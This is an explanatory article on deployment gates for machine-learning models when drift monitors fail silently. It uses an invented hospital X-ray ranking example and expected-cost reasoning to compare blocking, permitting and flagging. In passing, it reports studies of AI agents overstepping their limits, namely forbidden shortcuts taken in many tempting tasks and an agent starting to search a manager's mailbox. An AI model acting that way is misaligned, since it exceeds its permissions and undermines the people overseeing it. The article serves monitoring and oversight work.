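# What to do when the drift monitor fails: blocking, permitting or flagging the deployment of an AI model

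## What it means to make deployment depend on a drift monitor

A machine-learning model learns from past data, but the new data it works on may come to differ from that data, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or customers change their habits. Drift is any change, after testing, in a model's inputs, in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers, or in the model's own behaviour. A drift monitor compares a running model's inputs, outputs or actions with a reference and reports differences.

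An organisation may use a drift monitor only to learn when to retrain a model. Some organisations also deploy a model, or keep it in service, only while a working monitor checks it. The rule or software that enforces this condition is a gate, which controls whether a model may go live, reach more users or keep running. The difficulty is that the gate still has to block, permit or flag deployment when the monitor is down, silent, out of date or wrong.

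From here on, the example is an invented hospital group. Its model ranks chest X-rays by urgency so that radiologists, who still read every image, see the likely emergencies first. The group takes 2,400 chest X-rays a day, an average of 100 an hour. Every hour, the drift monitor compares the latest images and urgency scores with a reference set from the model's acceptance test. In a staged rollout, a new version of the model ranks 5% of the X-rays at first, then 25%, then all of them, while the old version stays available. If neither version can run, radiologists fall back to reading the X-rays in order of arrival.

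### Kinds of drift

The word "drift" covers several different changes. The last row of the table concerns agents, which are models that act through tools such as search, email or code.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The inputs | A new X-ray machine produces brighter images. |
| Concept drift | The correct answer for a given input | A new infection turns a faint haze, once routine, into an emergency. |
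| Prediction drift | The model's outputs | The share of X-rays that the model ranks as urgent climbs from 10% to 16%. |
| Behavioural drift | An agent's way of working | An agent that drafted emails from one contact record starts to search a manager's mailbox. |

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies on monitoring, describes the first three kinds of drift as changes in probability distributions. If X stands for the inputs, Y for the correct answer and Ŷ for the model's answer, data drift is a change in P(X), prediction drift is a change in P(Ŷ), and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of an answer given the input. Concept drift is usually harmful, though the other two may not be, and it is hard to detect because the correct answers tend to arrive late or not at all. In the hospital, they arrive once a radiologist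 has read the image. If the haze looks the same and gets the same score as before, an hourly test of images and scores cannot detect that it now indicates something different.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of the change. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shopping site whose logs show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format, making the logs wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) treats this last case, data corruption, separately from real drift because the inputs change but the relation the model should learn does not, so retraining only fits the model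 to the fault.

With agents, choosing the reference is more of a problem. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline and compares later ones with it. One of his examples is a compliance agent that begins to keep intermediate results in its chat history instead of the memory tool meant for them. His figures on how often this happens come from simulation, so only the definitions are useful. Some variation is normal. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) separates progressive change from the differences that appear whenever a model gets the same prompt twice.

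A monitor that compares an agent with its own past can still miss overreach that stays constant. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting forbidden shortcut. No attacker was involved. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of their runs. Because every task contained a temptation, these are not rates for everyday use. Each model's rate hardly varied between repeated runs (the standard deviation stayed below 0.02), so a monitor that compared this week's conduct with last week's could find no change to report. To catch steady overreach, the monitor has to compare the agent's conduct with a list of what the agent may do.

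### From model to monitor to gate

*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training chapter on secure AI, breaks a drift test into four steps. In the hospital, the monitor first takes two sets of data, the reference images and the last hour's images. It then reduces each set to a description, such as a histogram of brightness. Next, it computes a distance between the two descriptions. Finally, it estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce and raises an alarm if the measured distance is well beyond that. Checking accuracy alone cannot replace this test. The chapter cites work by Kore and colleagues (2024) in which a dedicated drift detector detected a large shift in the data caused by COVID-19 that overall accuracy failed to reveal.

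The gate receives the result as a monitor status. Everyone plans for two statuses, "normal" and "alarm", but the monitor may also have too little data to detect drift, its last result may be stale, or the gate may be unable to reach it. Monitor failure means any state in which the monitor would not report drift if drift occurred. This includes those three cases, as well as a monitor that keeps reporting "normal" every hour because it is reading the wrong folder.

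A gate can act on the status at four points:

- At first release it decides whether a version goes into use at all.
- During a rollout it decides whether a version may move from 5% of the X-rays to 25%, or from 25% to all of them.
- In continued service it decides, every hour in the hospital's case, whether the model may go on ranking.
- At a single request or action it decides about one case only. An X-ray of a kind missing from the acceptance test might go straight to a radiologist without a rank.

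Software engineers have long used gates that control a single action. The Coder Cafe's *fail open fail closed* describes a service that approves or rejects every machine reboot. If the service cannot reach a system it depends on for a critical part of the decision, it rejects the reboot.

The harm from blocking a model depends on when it happens. Blocking a wider rollout leaves the hospital with its existing service, so the main loss is delay, whereas stopping a model already in use takes away something radiologists have arranged their day around. The same monitor failure can therefore justify blocking at one point and a milder response at another, even for the same model.

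### A new version has no history

A new version has produced no drift alarms on the morning of its release, but this is not evidence in its favour because it has not yet processed any live X-rays. A gate that checks only for alarms would pass every new version. The gate therefore has to check both whether the monitor has detected drift and whether it could detect drift in this version at all. The monitor may be unable to do so because nobody has connected it to the new version's outputs, or because the new version scores urgency from 0 to 100 where the old one used 0 to 1, which makes the reference scores meaningless. Rath's method has a related problem. An agent has no baseline until it has completed its first 20 interactions, and anything it does wrong in them becomes part of the baseline.

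The first evidence usually comes from shadow running, in which the new version processes live inputs next to the old one and engineers log its outputs without acting on them. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. Each new version had to pass compatibility checks, tests in isolation and shadow running before activation. Shadow running exposed 40% of upgrade regressions that the isolated tests alone could not show. When they replaced the old version without these stages, the arm succeeded at 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the stages, it succeeded at 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. That is a modest loss in task success, although results from a simulated arm may not hold in a hospital.

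The next step is a small first stage of live deployment. Radiologists never see the new ranking during shadow running, so shadow running cannot show whether they start to skim the images at the bottom of the list. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a first stage with about 10% of live traffic, under the same drift detection as the version already in service. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows full deployment only after engineers have tested both the monitoring and the rollback to the old version.

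But a small stage also gives the monitor little data. At 5% the new version ranks 120 X-rays a day, or five an hour if they arrive evenly. Suppose it normally marks 10% of them as urgent and a fault doubles that to 20%. An hour without a single urgent mark would then occur 59% of the time in normal running and 33% of the time with the fault, so one hour's result is very weak evidence. With all 100 of an hour's X-rays, the fault would raise the expected number of urgent marks from 10 to 20, and the normal count usually varies by only about 3. The 5% stage needs 20 hours to collect 100 X-rays and the 25% stage needs four. In shadow running the new version can process every X-ray, so the monitor gets 100 in the first hour. This is a good reason for the hospital to start with shadow running, and to count an hourly "normal" at the 5% stage as "insufficient data".

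Staging can also do more harm than good. Sadeghian and colleagues compared ways of responding to drift on 13 data streams, and put every retrained model through a two-stage trial on part of the traffic. When they gave each retraining the same low penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams, because useful updates arrived sooner. They also gave every wrong prediction the same penalty, which does not suit an X-ray model well, since missing an emergency is a very different error from moving a case up the queue needlessly.

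The old version has to be usable as well as available. A model depends on the steps that prepare its data, so *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats rollback as restoring the whole configuration. If the hospital changes how it crops images for the new version, the old version needs the old cropping back. Even in the robot experiment, where Qin and colleagues had deliberately built in a rollback, it worked in only 79.8% of cases where drift occurred after activation.

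### Block, permit or flag

When the monitor gives no valid result, the gate can block, permit or flag the deployment. Blocking means refusing the release, or taking the running version out of service so that the fallback takes over. Permitting means continuing as if the monitor had reported "normal". Flagging means letting deployment continue under stated restrictions, or holding it until a named person decides. In either case, the flag records which evidence is missing. In the hospital, a flag might keep the new version at 5% and send a message to the radiologist in charge.

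A flag, in this sense, takes up somebody's time. Writing a line to a log file that nobody has to read has the same effect as permitting the deployment, because it neither restricts the deployment nor holds it for review. Sadeghian and colleagues set the cost of each alert at 5% of the cost of a retraining, so that escalating without limit adds to the total cost. Their alerts respond to suspected drift rather than to a broken monitor.

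Engineers say a gate "fails closed" if it automatically blocks deployment when it cannot get a valid result, and "fails open" if it automatically permits deployment. A "fail-safe" system goes to its least harmful state when it fails, whether that means blocking or permitting deployment.

An electric lock on a fire exit releases when the power fails, so that people can get out, while a vault stays locked, so that thieves cannot get in. The fire exit fails open and the vault fails closed, but both are fail-safe. (Lock makers use the terms differently, with "fail-safe" for any lock that opens without power and "fail-secure" for any that stays shut.) BS 7273-4, the British standard for releasing fire exits of this kind, covers a case closer to a broken drift monitor. Under the standard, as quoted on the Scottish Government's *Building standards* pages, the doors should in principle release upon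 "any failure of the fire detection and alarm system", just as they should when the alarm operates or the power fails.

Security engineers also consider failures that someone causes on purpose. If a lock opens when it loses power, a burglar can cut the power, as *reliability security and ai risk notes from infosec textbook* points out. A gate that fails open has the same weakness, since anyone in a hurry to release a model has a reason to switch off the monitor.

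A gate that fails closed is not necessarily safe. If the hospital's gate blocks the model and the old version cannot run either, radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind forty routine images. If the gate permits the model, a drifting model may put that patient last. The terms "open" and "closed" are not enough to determine which harm is smaller, because that depends on the model and its fallback.

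The case for closed as the default goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They were writing about which users and programs may access which stored information, and they held that a system should refuse access by default and list the conditions for granting it. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who ought to have access and who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who ought to stay out, which nobody may notice.

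The same argument applies to the wording of a deployment gate. "Release unless the monitor reports drift" is a rule of exclusion. If the monitor fails, it lets every version through and nobody is alerted. "Release only on a normal result for this version, less than an hour old" is a rule of permission. If the monitor fails, this rule stops the release, and the team that wanted it will ask why. The assumption that refusal is harmless carries over less well. Refusing a new release is often nearly harmless, but refusing to let a model already in use keep running may not be. Saltzer and Schroeder counted keeping authorised users from their information as one of three kinds of security violation, and they described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

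## How to tell that the monitor has failed

The rule "release only on a normal result for this version, less than an hour old" works only if the gate can distinguish a normal result from no result. Many monitors send a message only when they detect drift, so an hour without messages could mean that nothing has drifted or that the monitor has stopped. A gate with just two statuses, "alarm" and "no alarm", records both as "no alarm". Counting every missing result as an alarm would be more cautious, but engineers would then search for drift that isn't there, and after a few such searches they might stop taking alarms seriously.

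### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm function in the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stopped in the early afternoon without notice to the operators. Three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees. The operators did not know and "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, which reported a joint US-Canadian task force's findings. The blackout eventually cut power to 50 million people in eight states and Canada.

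The operators did talk to people outside the control room. Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, reported that FirstEnergy and the regional group that monitored power flows spoke at least three times while the trouble was growing. Operators may find it easier to discount such calls when their screen shows no alarms.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, published in April 2004, lists the silent alarm failure among the direct causes, as The Register (2004) noted. The task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* puts "inadequate situational awareness" at FirstEnergy first among three groups of causes. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, objected to blaming equipment. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives "the alarm processor failed" as an example of what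 does not count as a cause, because the causes lay in what people and organisations decided, did or failed to do. The two views are compatible, because alarm software will stop sooner or later, and whether anyone finds out depends on what the organisation has arranged.

NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires grid operators to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies them when the alarm software fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of the coordinators who oversee them. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stall of the alarm software should not also disable the monitor. However, *TOP-010-1(i)* accepts operator logs, printouts or system specifications as evidence, so a company may be able to show compliance without ever stopping its alarm software to check that the notification arrives.

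### Six failures and their signs

Drift monitors can fail loudly or silently, a distinction *FailureAtlas* (2026) draws in its catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models. A loud failure produces an error, a crash or a timeout. In a silent failure, the system passes every standard health check but does its work incorrectly.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the best record of how monitoring fails silently. It documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu ran with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu and an AI model classified the failures, without independent reviewers. The cases help explain how such failures happen, but they come from a single system and can't be used to estimate how often others fail.

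An unreachable monitor is the easiest failure to notice if the gate requests a result from it, because the request times out or returns an error. If the gate only waits for alarms, it gets no sign that the monitor has crashed. In Wu's system, the script that monitored other jobs crashed on a malformed character. A quirk of the operating system's command language had disabled the script's own failure alarm, and the script stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

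A monitor running on old data still responds to every request. If the hospital starts saving its X-rays to a new server while the monitor keeps reading the old one, the time stamp of the newest image the monitor reads will stop advancing. Results that match to the last decimal place for several hours are also suspicious, since real X-rays vary.

Too few samples, as at the 5% stage, also tend to produce a normal result. This problem shows in the number of images behind each result, which can be as low as zero. Wu spent weeks investigating a backup that failed for 60 days. During that time the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools. They returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. The tools now record a blocked lookup separately from an empty one.

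An outdated reference can cause too many alarms or too few. If the hospital replaces its scanners and approves a retrained model but keeps the old reference, the monitor will probably raise alarms all day, which attracts attention. If the approved reference contains newer, brighter images, an old reference may make a scanner that has slipped back to dim images look normal. In both cases, the identifier and date of the reference in use differ from those in the approval. Software can load the wrong file by accident. One of Wu's components looked for a register in three wrong places, then ran without its usual filter for five days. It recorded this in a log that nobody read, and its tests passed because they used the same wrong locations.

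Sometimes the monitor detects drift but nobody receives the alert. When the gateway for Wu's messages went down for nine hours, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The sign of this failure is an alert in the monitor's log that nobody has acknowledged.

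When a new version of the model is released, the monitor may still be attached only to the old version and continue to report, correctly, that the old version is "normal". Each result therefore needs a version number, and the number of images that the new version ranked should match the number that the monitor received from it. Wu describes a job that had passed its tests and appeared in the job register but never ran, because nobody had added the line that schedules it. As a result, there was no log to check for errors. Wu's remedy is a program that compares the register with the jobs actually scheduled.

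### How often failures stay silent

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) defines a measurement as blind to a failure if it produces the same values when the system is failing as when it is healthy, and no other signal in use reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental if an available check would reveal the failure but nobody has installed it, and structural if no available signal could reveal it. The monitor on the wrong server is an incidental case because the time stamps would reveal the failure. Bajaj also cites a case from *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

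Bajaj divides failures into six classes, one for each layer of a deployed system, and uses them to classify a collection of incidents. Each class is meant to identify a responsible team and a remedy. The counts of silent incidents below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Class | What fails | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | The model's outputs shift without a known update | 4 | 2 |
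| Infrastructure | The servers and services that run the model | 4 | 0 |
| Integration | The connection between model and application | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | The measurements that should detect other failures | 5 | 5 |
| Safety and compliance | Adherence to law, policy or data rules | 13 | 8 |
| Operational | Alert coverage, written procedures, escalation | 0 | none to count |

A broken drift monitor is mainly an evaluation failure, although Bajaj classes an alert that reaches the wrong team as an operational one. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) also treat monitoring, one of the eleven layers in their scheme, as something that can fail.

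The classes are a reasonable checklist, but the incident figures are weak. Of the "50 real-world production incidents" in the abstract, 36 come from public records. Bajaj composed the other 14, including all six operational ones, from anonymised patterns. The main finding, that 53% of incidents were silent, excludes these composites and rests on 19 of the 36 public cases. But five of those 19 are evaluation failures, which are silent by Bajaj's definition. Without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also calls the operational class silent by definition in the abstract, but in the body of the paper describes operational failures as delayed and the evaluation class as the silent one.

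Bajaj labelled every incident. A second reader, Pandey, sorted 20 of them and chose the same class each time. Pandey had only the class definitions and the incident descriptions, so the agreement supports the classes but does not test the judgement that an incident was silent. Bajaj also cites a paper by Pandey, and discloses this. Bajaj's reference list gives the wrong title and authors for Wu's paper.

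Better-documented figures exist for the narrower setting of serving language models. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, examined 156 high-severity incidents on a large language-model platform and found that automatic detection had caught 74%. In a related analysis of 156 incidents, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, report agreement between labellers of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Serving failures tend to be easy to notice, so the 74% probably overstates how well monitoring works in general. None of these figures measures how often a drift monitor itself fails, and any count of silent failures will miss those that nobody has noticed yet.

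### Missing evidence and the five statuses

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a rule for AI agents that applies equally well to gates: missing evidence is not a verified negative. An agent that diagnoses "no outage" because it cannot reach the measurements breaks the rule. In Song's method a written contract lists the evidence that each decision requires, and at run time the software gives every item one of four statuses:

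- Resolved: the lookup returned a value.
- Empty match: the lookup worked and found nothing.
- Lookup error: the lookup failed.
- Stale: the value is too old to use.

If any required item is unresolved, the agent must name it and either withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a responsible person. The software must never convert an empty match or a lookup error into a default such as zero or "false". The contract must specify whether an empty match counts as a real negative, based on how completely the source covers the cases.

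Song tested the rule on a small program that allocates electrical power between two sites. Demand was 600 kW. One site had 400 kW to spare, and the other had no record of its spare power. A version that replaced the missing record with zero reported a shortage of 200 kW, while the version that followed the rule returned "insufficient evidence" and identified the site with the missing record. When the record did show zero, both versions correctly reported the shortage. The test involved no language model, and Song constructed the figures in the paper's other case study for illustration. The test therefore clearly demonstrates the error but provides no evidence of how much the rule would improve a working system.

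The hospital's gate needs five statuses, because a result that does arrive may be good or bad.

| Monitor status | What the gate has received | Song's evidence status |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A recent result from enough images, without drift | Resolved |
| Alarm | A recent result from enough images, with drift | Resolved |
| Insufficient data | A recent result from too few images | Empty match if there were none, otherwise no exact equivalent |
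| Stale | A result, or images behind it, past the age limit | Stale |
| Unreachable | An error or no answer | Lookup error |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If there is too little data, waiting may be enough. If the monitor is unreachable, an engineer has to fix it, and if it raises an alarm, someone has to examine the images. The interface also has to show these distinctions. Song warns that a program may return "insufficient evidence" and the interface may still display it as a green "Confirmed" card.

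A monitor that uses the wrong reference, or a test that no longer tests anything, still returns a result that Song would call resolved. The gate can assign the right status only if somebody also checks the monitor.

### Checking the monitor

A heartbeat is a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals, whether or not it has detected drift. A separate program checks how old the latest heartbeat is. Wu's watchdog now updates a file, and an independent job checks the file's age. A heartbeat alone shows only that some part of the program is running. One of Wu's weekly jobs recorded a success even when its call to the language model had failed. The hospital's monitor should therefore send its heartbeat last, after the comparison, and include the model version, the reference, the number of images and the time of the newest image. The gate can then check all of these against the approval.

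While a model is in service, the hospital's gate acts only when two hourly reports in a row are missing. If the monitor stops just after its nine o'clock report, the gate changes the status to "unreachable" at eleven, after the ten and eleven o'clock reports have failed to arrive. By then the model has ranked 200 images unobserved over about two hours. Acting on the first missed report would halve both figures, but would also cause a false alarm whenever a report was merely late. If one report in 100 is late by chance, false alarms would occur about every four days with a limit of one missed report, and about once in 14 months with a limit of two. This assumes that late reports are independent, which would not be true if a network fault delayed several in a row.

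A freshness limit sets how old a result can be and still count. Song's sample contract, for example, allows measurements up to 15 minutes old. The limit has to cover the images as well as the report. Otherwise, a monitor on the wrong server would pass by sending a new report about old images every hour.

The gate records "insufficient data" when the sample has fewer images than a set minimum, even if the test found no drift, because drift is harder to detect in a small sample. Suppose the share of urgent rankings rises from 10% to 16%. Among 100 images, the expected number of urgent rankings rises from 10 to 16, an increase of twice the usual variation. Among 200, it rises from 20 to 32, an increase of nearly three times the usual variation.

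In full service the monitor collects 200 images in two hours. At the 5% stage the new version ranks only five an hour, so the same test takes 40 hours to produce its first valid result, even though the heartbeat arrives on time throughout. If the monitor then tests the latest 200 images every hour, only five of them come from the faulty period an hour after a fault begins, and half still predate the fault after 20 hours. At this stage the gate would need a freshness limit of at least 40 hours for the images, although the report itself is never more than an hour old.

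To test alert delivery end to end, someone triggers an alert marked as a test. It travels by the same route as a real one, and the test succeeds only when the person on duty acknowledges it. The hospital should send some of these tests at night, because Wu's quiet-hours filter would have let a midday test through. The route also has to work when the monitored system is down, so Wu now sends gateway failure alerts through a channel that does not use the gateway.

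The most demanding check is to send inputs with known drift through the monitor. The hospital could brighten 200 old X-rays and feed them in by the same route as live images, marked so that they stay out of the radiologists' list and the ordinary statistics. The monitor should raise an alarm for these X-rays but not for an unaltered set. The unaltered set is needed because a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass the first half of the test. Wu uses the same method and calls it sabotage validation. It exposed 67 checks that had run empty code for months and counted as passed every time. Wu discovered them after deliberately introducing a violation and finding that the new check for it did not fail.

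Seeded drift tests only the kinds of drift that somebody has thought of. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, mostly because nobody had considered that kind of failure. The checks added afterwards would largely block a repeat of 13. People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read it. In the hospital, a radiologist could spend that time comparing a sample of the model's rankings with the images. This might also help the hospital notice the new infection, whose faint haze the monitor does not detect as a change.

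## Whether to block, permit or flag

When the hospital's gate records the monitor as "stale" or "unreachable", it has to act before anyone knows whether the model is working properly or has drifted. A reasonable way to choose is to compare the benefit lost by blocking a sound model with the undetected harm from permitting a faulty one, weighting each by its probability.

### The expected cost of each response

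The comparison needs five estimates:

- q is the probability that the model is faulty, given that the monitor is silent (here, that the gate has no valid result from it).
- L is the loss if a faulty model serves for one day.
- D is the cost of blocking the model for one day.
- c is the cost of a day's human review.
- r is the share of the harm that the review catches.

Permitting the model has an expected loss of qL. Blocking it has a loss of D, whether or not the model is faulty. Flagging it has an expected loss of c + (1 − r)qL, because the hospital pays for the review and still bears any harm the reviewers miss. The gate should use the response with the smallest expected loss.

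One unit of loss is the loss from delaying the new version by one day. Suppose a faulty model causes a loss of L = 200 a day, because emergencies wait at the bottom of the list. Under a flag, a radiologist skims the images that the model ranked low, which adds a loss of c = 0.5 a day and prevents r = 0.8 of the loss from a faulty model. The new release in the table would rank every X-ray. The hospital and these figures are invented.

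| Situation | q | D | Permit | Block | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New release | 1% | 1 | 2 | 1 | **0.9** |
| Running model | 0.1% | 10 | **0.2** | 10 | 0.54 |
| Running model, after a change that may have broken both monitor and model | 10% | 10 | 20 | 10 | **4.5** |

For the new release, permitting has an expected loss of 2, which is 1% of 200. Flagging has an expected loss of 0.9, made up of 0.5 for the review and 0.4 for the fifth of the harm that the review misses. This is only slightly less than the loss of 1 from blocking, and blocking would be the better choice if the review caught less than 75% of the harm.

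The hospital needs only a rough estimate of q. Flagging has a lower expected loss than permitting when q is above c/(rL), and a lower expected loss than blocking when q is below (D − c)/((1 − r)L). The figures above give the following ranges.

| | Permit | Flag | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | q below 0.31% | 0.31% to 1.25% | above 1.25% |
| Running model | q below 0.31% | 0.31% to 23.75% | above 23.75% |

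The value of q depends heavily on why the monitor is silent. Suppose the model is faulty on 10 days in 10,000, and the monitor fails on 1% of days for unrelated reasons. The monitor's silence is then no evidence about the model, and q is 0.1%. Now suppose that whatever makes the model faulty also stops the monitor, as a new image format from the scanner supplier might. The monitor is then silent on all 10 faulty days and on about 100 ordinary ones, so q is 10 in 110, or about 9%. The model is still working on most silent days, but a fault on a silent day is about 90 times as likely as in the first case.

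In the last row of the first table, which describes such a shared cause, flagging beats blocking only if the review catches more than 52.5% of the harm, since 0.5 + (1 − r) × 20 must be less than 10. Reviewers may catch less than that if they depend on the component that broke. For example, if the new format cuts off the edge of each image, the radiologist who checks the model's ranking can't see the missing part either.

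### Why a new release and a running model need different defaults

Delaying a release causes a smaller loss than stopping a model in use, and this difference in D is enough to change which option is best, even when the two models are equally doubtful. With q at 2%, blocking gives the lowest loss for the new release, at 1 compared with 1.3 for flagging. For the running model, the loss from flagging is still 1.3, but the loss from blocking is 10.

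A new release also tends to have a higher q, since it has no record of live service. The sensible default is therefore to hold a new release until the monitor works or a named person has reviewed what evidence is missing.

For the running model, permitting has the lowest loss in the table after an ordinary monitor failure. I would be wary of making it the default, because it loses only 0.34 a day less than flagging if the cause is unrelated, but 15.5 a day more if the cause is shared.

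The two balance when the chance of a shared cause is about 2%. A flag with a time limit is the better default unless engineers are at least 98% sure that the failure is unrelated to the model.

In a small first stage, where the new version reads only 5% of the X-rays, a faulty version can do only about a twentieth of the harm. L therefore falls to 10, and permitting the version to stay at 5% while engineers repair the monitor has an expected loss of just 0.1 a day. But the stage is meant to provide evidence, and it provides very little without a monitor, so that time shouldn't count towards a move to 25%.

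Delay can also do harm. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, rushed out a change to protect its customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular programming framework. The change broke 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes such decisions as a trade-off between security and reliability, which people make even if they don't realize it. If the hospital's new version corrects a tendency to overlook collapsed lungs, each day of delay keeps the faulty version in use. D might then be 10 instead of 1, and blocking would be by far the worst response at any q below 5%.

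### Three published positions

The strictest position on missing evidence comes from Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*. Their gate, which an IT consulting firm uses, decides whether to release systems that look up documents before they answer a question. They call their principle "no implicit pass": absent evidence may lead to a human review or to a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to a release. For each test case, the gate applies these rules in order:

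1. If the case has no results at all, it is not evaluable.
2. If a result failed and is on a fixed critical list, or the team has set it to block, the gate blocks.
3. If any other result failed, the case goes to manual review, unless the team only observes that measure.
4. Otherwise the case passes.

A single blocked case blocks the whole version. If none of the cases can be evaluated, the version can't be evaluated either. If only some of them can't be evaluated, the version goes to manual review.

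As written, the rules detect missing evidence only when a case has no results at all. Suppose the hospital's new version passes its accuracy test, but the drift monitor has crashed and left no entry. The version still passes the gate, because the case has a result and nothing has failed. The software partly fixes this by recording timeouts as results and malformed scores as failures. But a monitor that never started records nothing, like the job in Wu's system that nobody had scheduled. The gate needs a list of required results, as in Song's contracts, so that it can detect which one is missing.

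Zeloni and colleagues tested AI judges, which are models that score another model's answers, and a statistical comparison of old and new versions, but not the missing-evidence rule. The statistical comparison estimates the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. In its stricter setting, it calls for review when that probability reaches 40% and blocks the new version at 80%. With this setting, it still released 22% to 35% of simulated versions whose pass rate had dropped by five percentage points, depending on the number of test cases. A simple comparison of pass rates released more of them, 29% to 42%.

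*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) addresses a different problem, that good scores in some areas can hide a defect in another. Bousetouane's index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on behaviour, operating context, compliance and governance, and combines the scores in a geometric mean. An agent with three scores of 99 and a governance score of 30 would get 73, enough for "ready with caveats", which starts at 65. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks. For example, an agent that has a critical safety failure or lacks mandatory compliance evidence can't score above 64, however good its average. The agent also can't be released until there is sufficient evidence for every area.

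Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations in finance and healthcare, of which eight failed a separate set of tests and four passed. The index ranked them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores worse than a randomly chosen pass, so 0.5 is chance.) However, the hard blocks didn't affect this result. All six blocked configurations had averages below 57 before the cap, and the scores before and after the cap are identical in every row of his results. He reports an AUC of 0.97 without the cap, but identical scores must give identical AUCs. Every configuration also had a score in all four areas, so the test didn't show what happens when one is missing. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, whose tool implements the index.

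A third position is that the choice depends on the product. In *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done*, Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko (2026) describe a gate in the customer-care assistant of Wix, a website-building company. The gate hides procedures that can't succeed for a given account, such as connecting a web domain on a plan that doesn't include one. They write that whether the gate should fail open or closed when it can't read the account's state "depends on the product risk" and not on the gate's design. They add that the policy must be explicit and tested.

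They studied the gate in normal operation and did not test what happens when it cannot read the account. Over about a month, it removed 59.4% of the message and procedure pairs it examined. When they replayed 1,000 conversations without the gate, all chosen because a relevant procedure had been blocked, the assistant selected a blocked procedure in 78. Their setting shows why the right choice varies. Each procedure repeats the checks when it runs, so a gate that fails open usually does little worse than lead the user to a dead end. An X-ray ranking has no such second check until a radiologist reaches the image.

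The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zeloni et al. and Bousetouane write about releases, where blocking often does little harm, while Ashkenazi et al. write about a service in use. The expected-cost rule follows the third position, since L and D are measures of product risk. Its weakness, which fixed rules avoid, is that someone has to supply the estimates. A team that wants its release could put q at 0.2% instead of 1%. The expected cost would then be 0.4 for permitting, 0.58 for flagging and 1 for blocking, so the release would go ahead without review. The hospital should therefore agree on the figures before any failure occurs, and keep a short list of conditions that no estimate can override.

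### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's cloud services use software called Service Control to check that each request has permission and stays within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the software's failure. On 29 May 2025 Google added a quota check that couldn't handle bad data. The region-by-region rollout didn't reveal the fault because no policy yet triggered the new code. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

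Requests to Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products failed as a result. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the failing check within about 40 minutes. In one large region, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting software overloaded its database. Google promised to separate the functions of Service Control and make it fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails.

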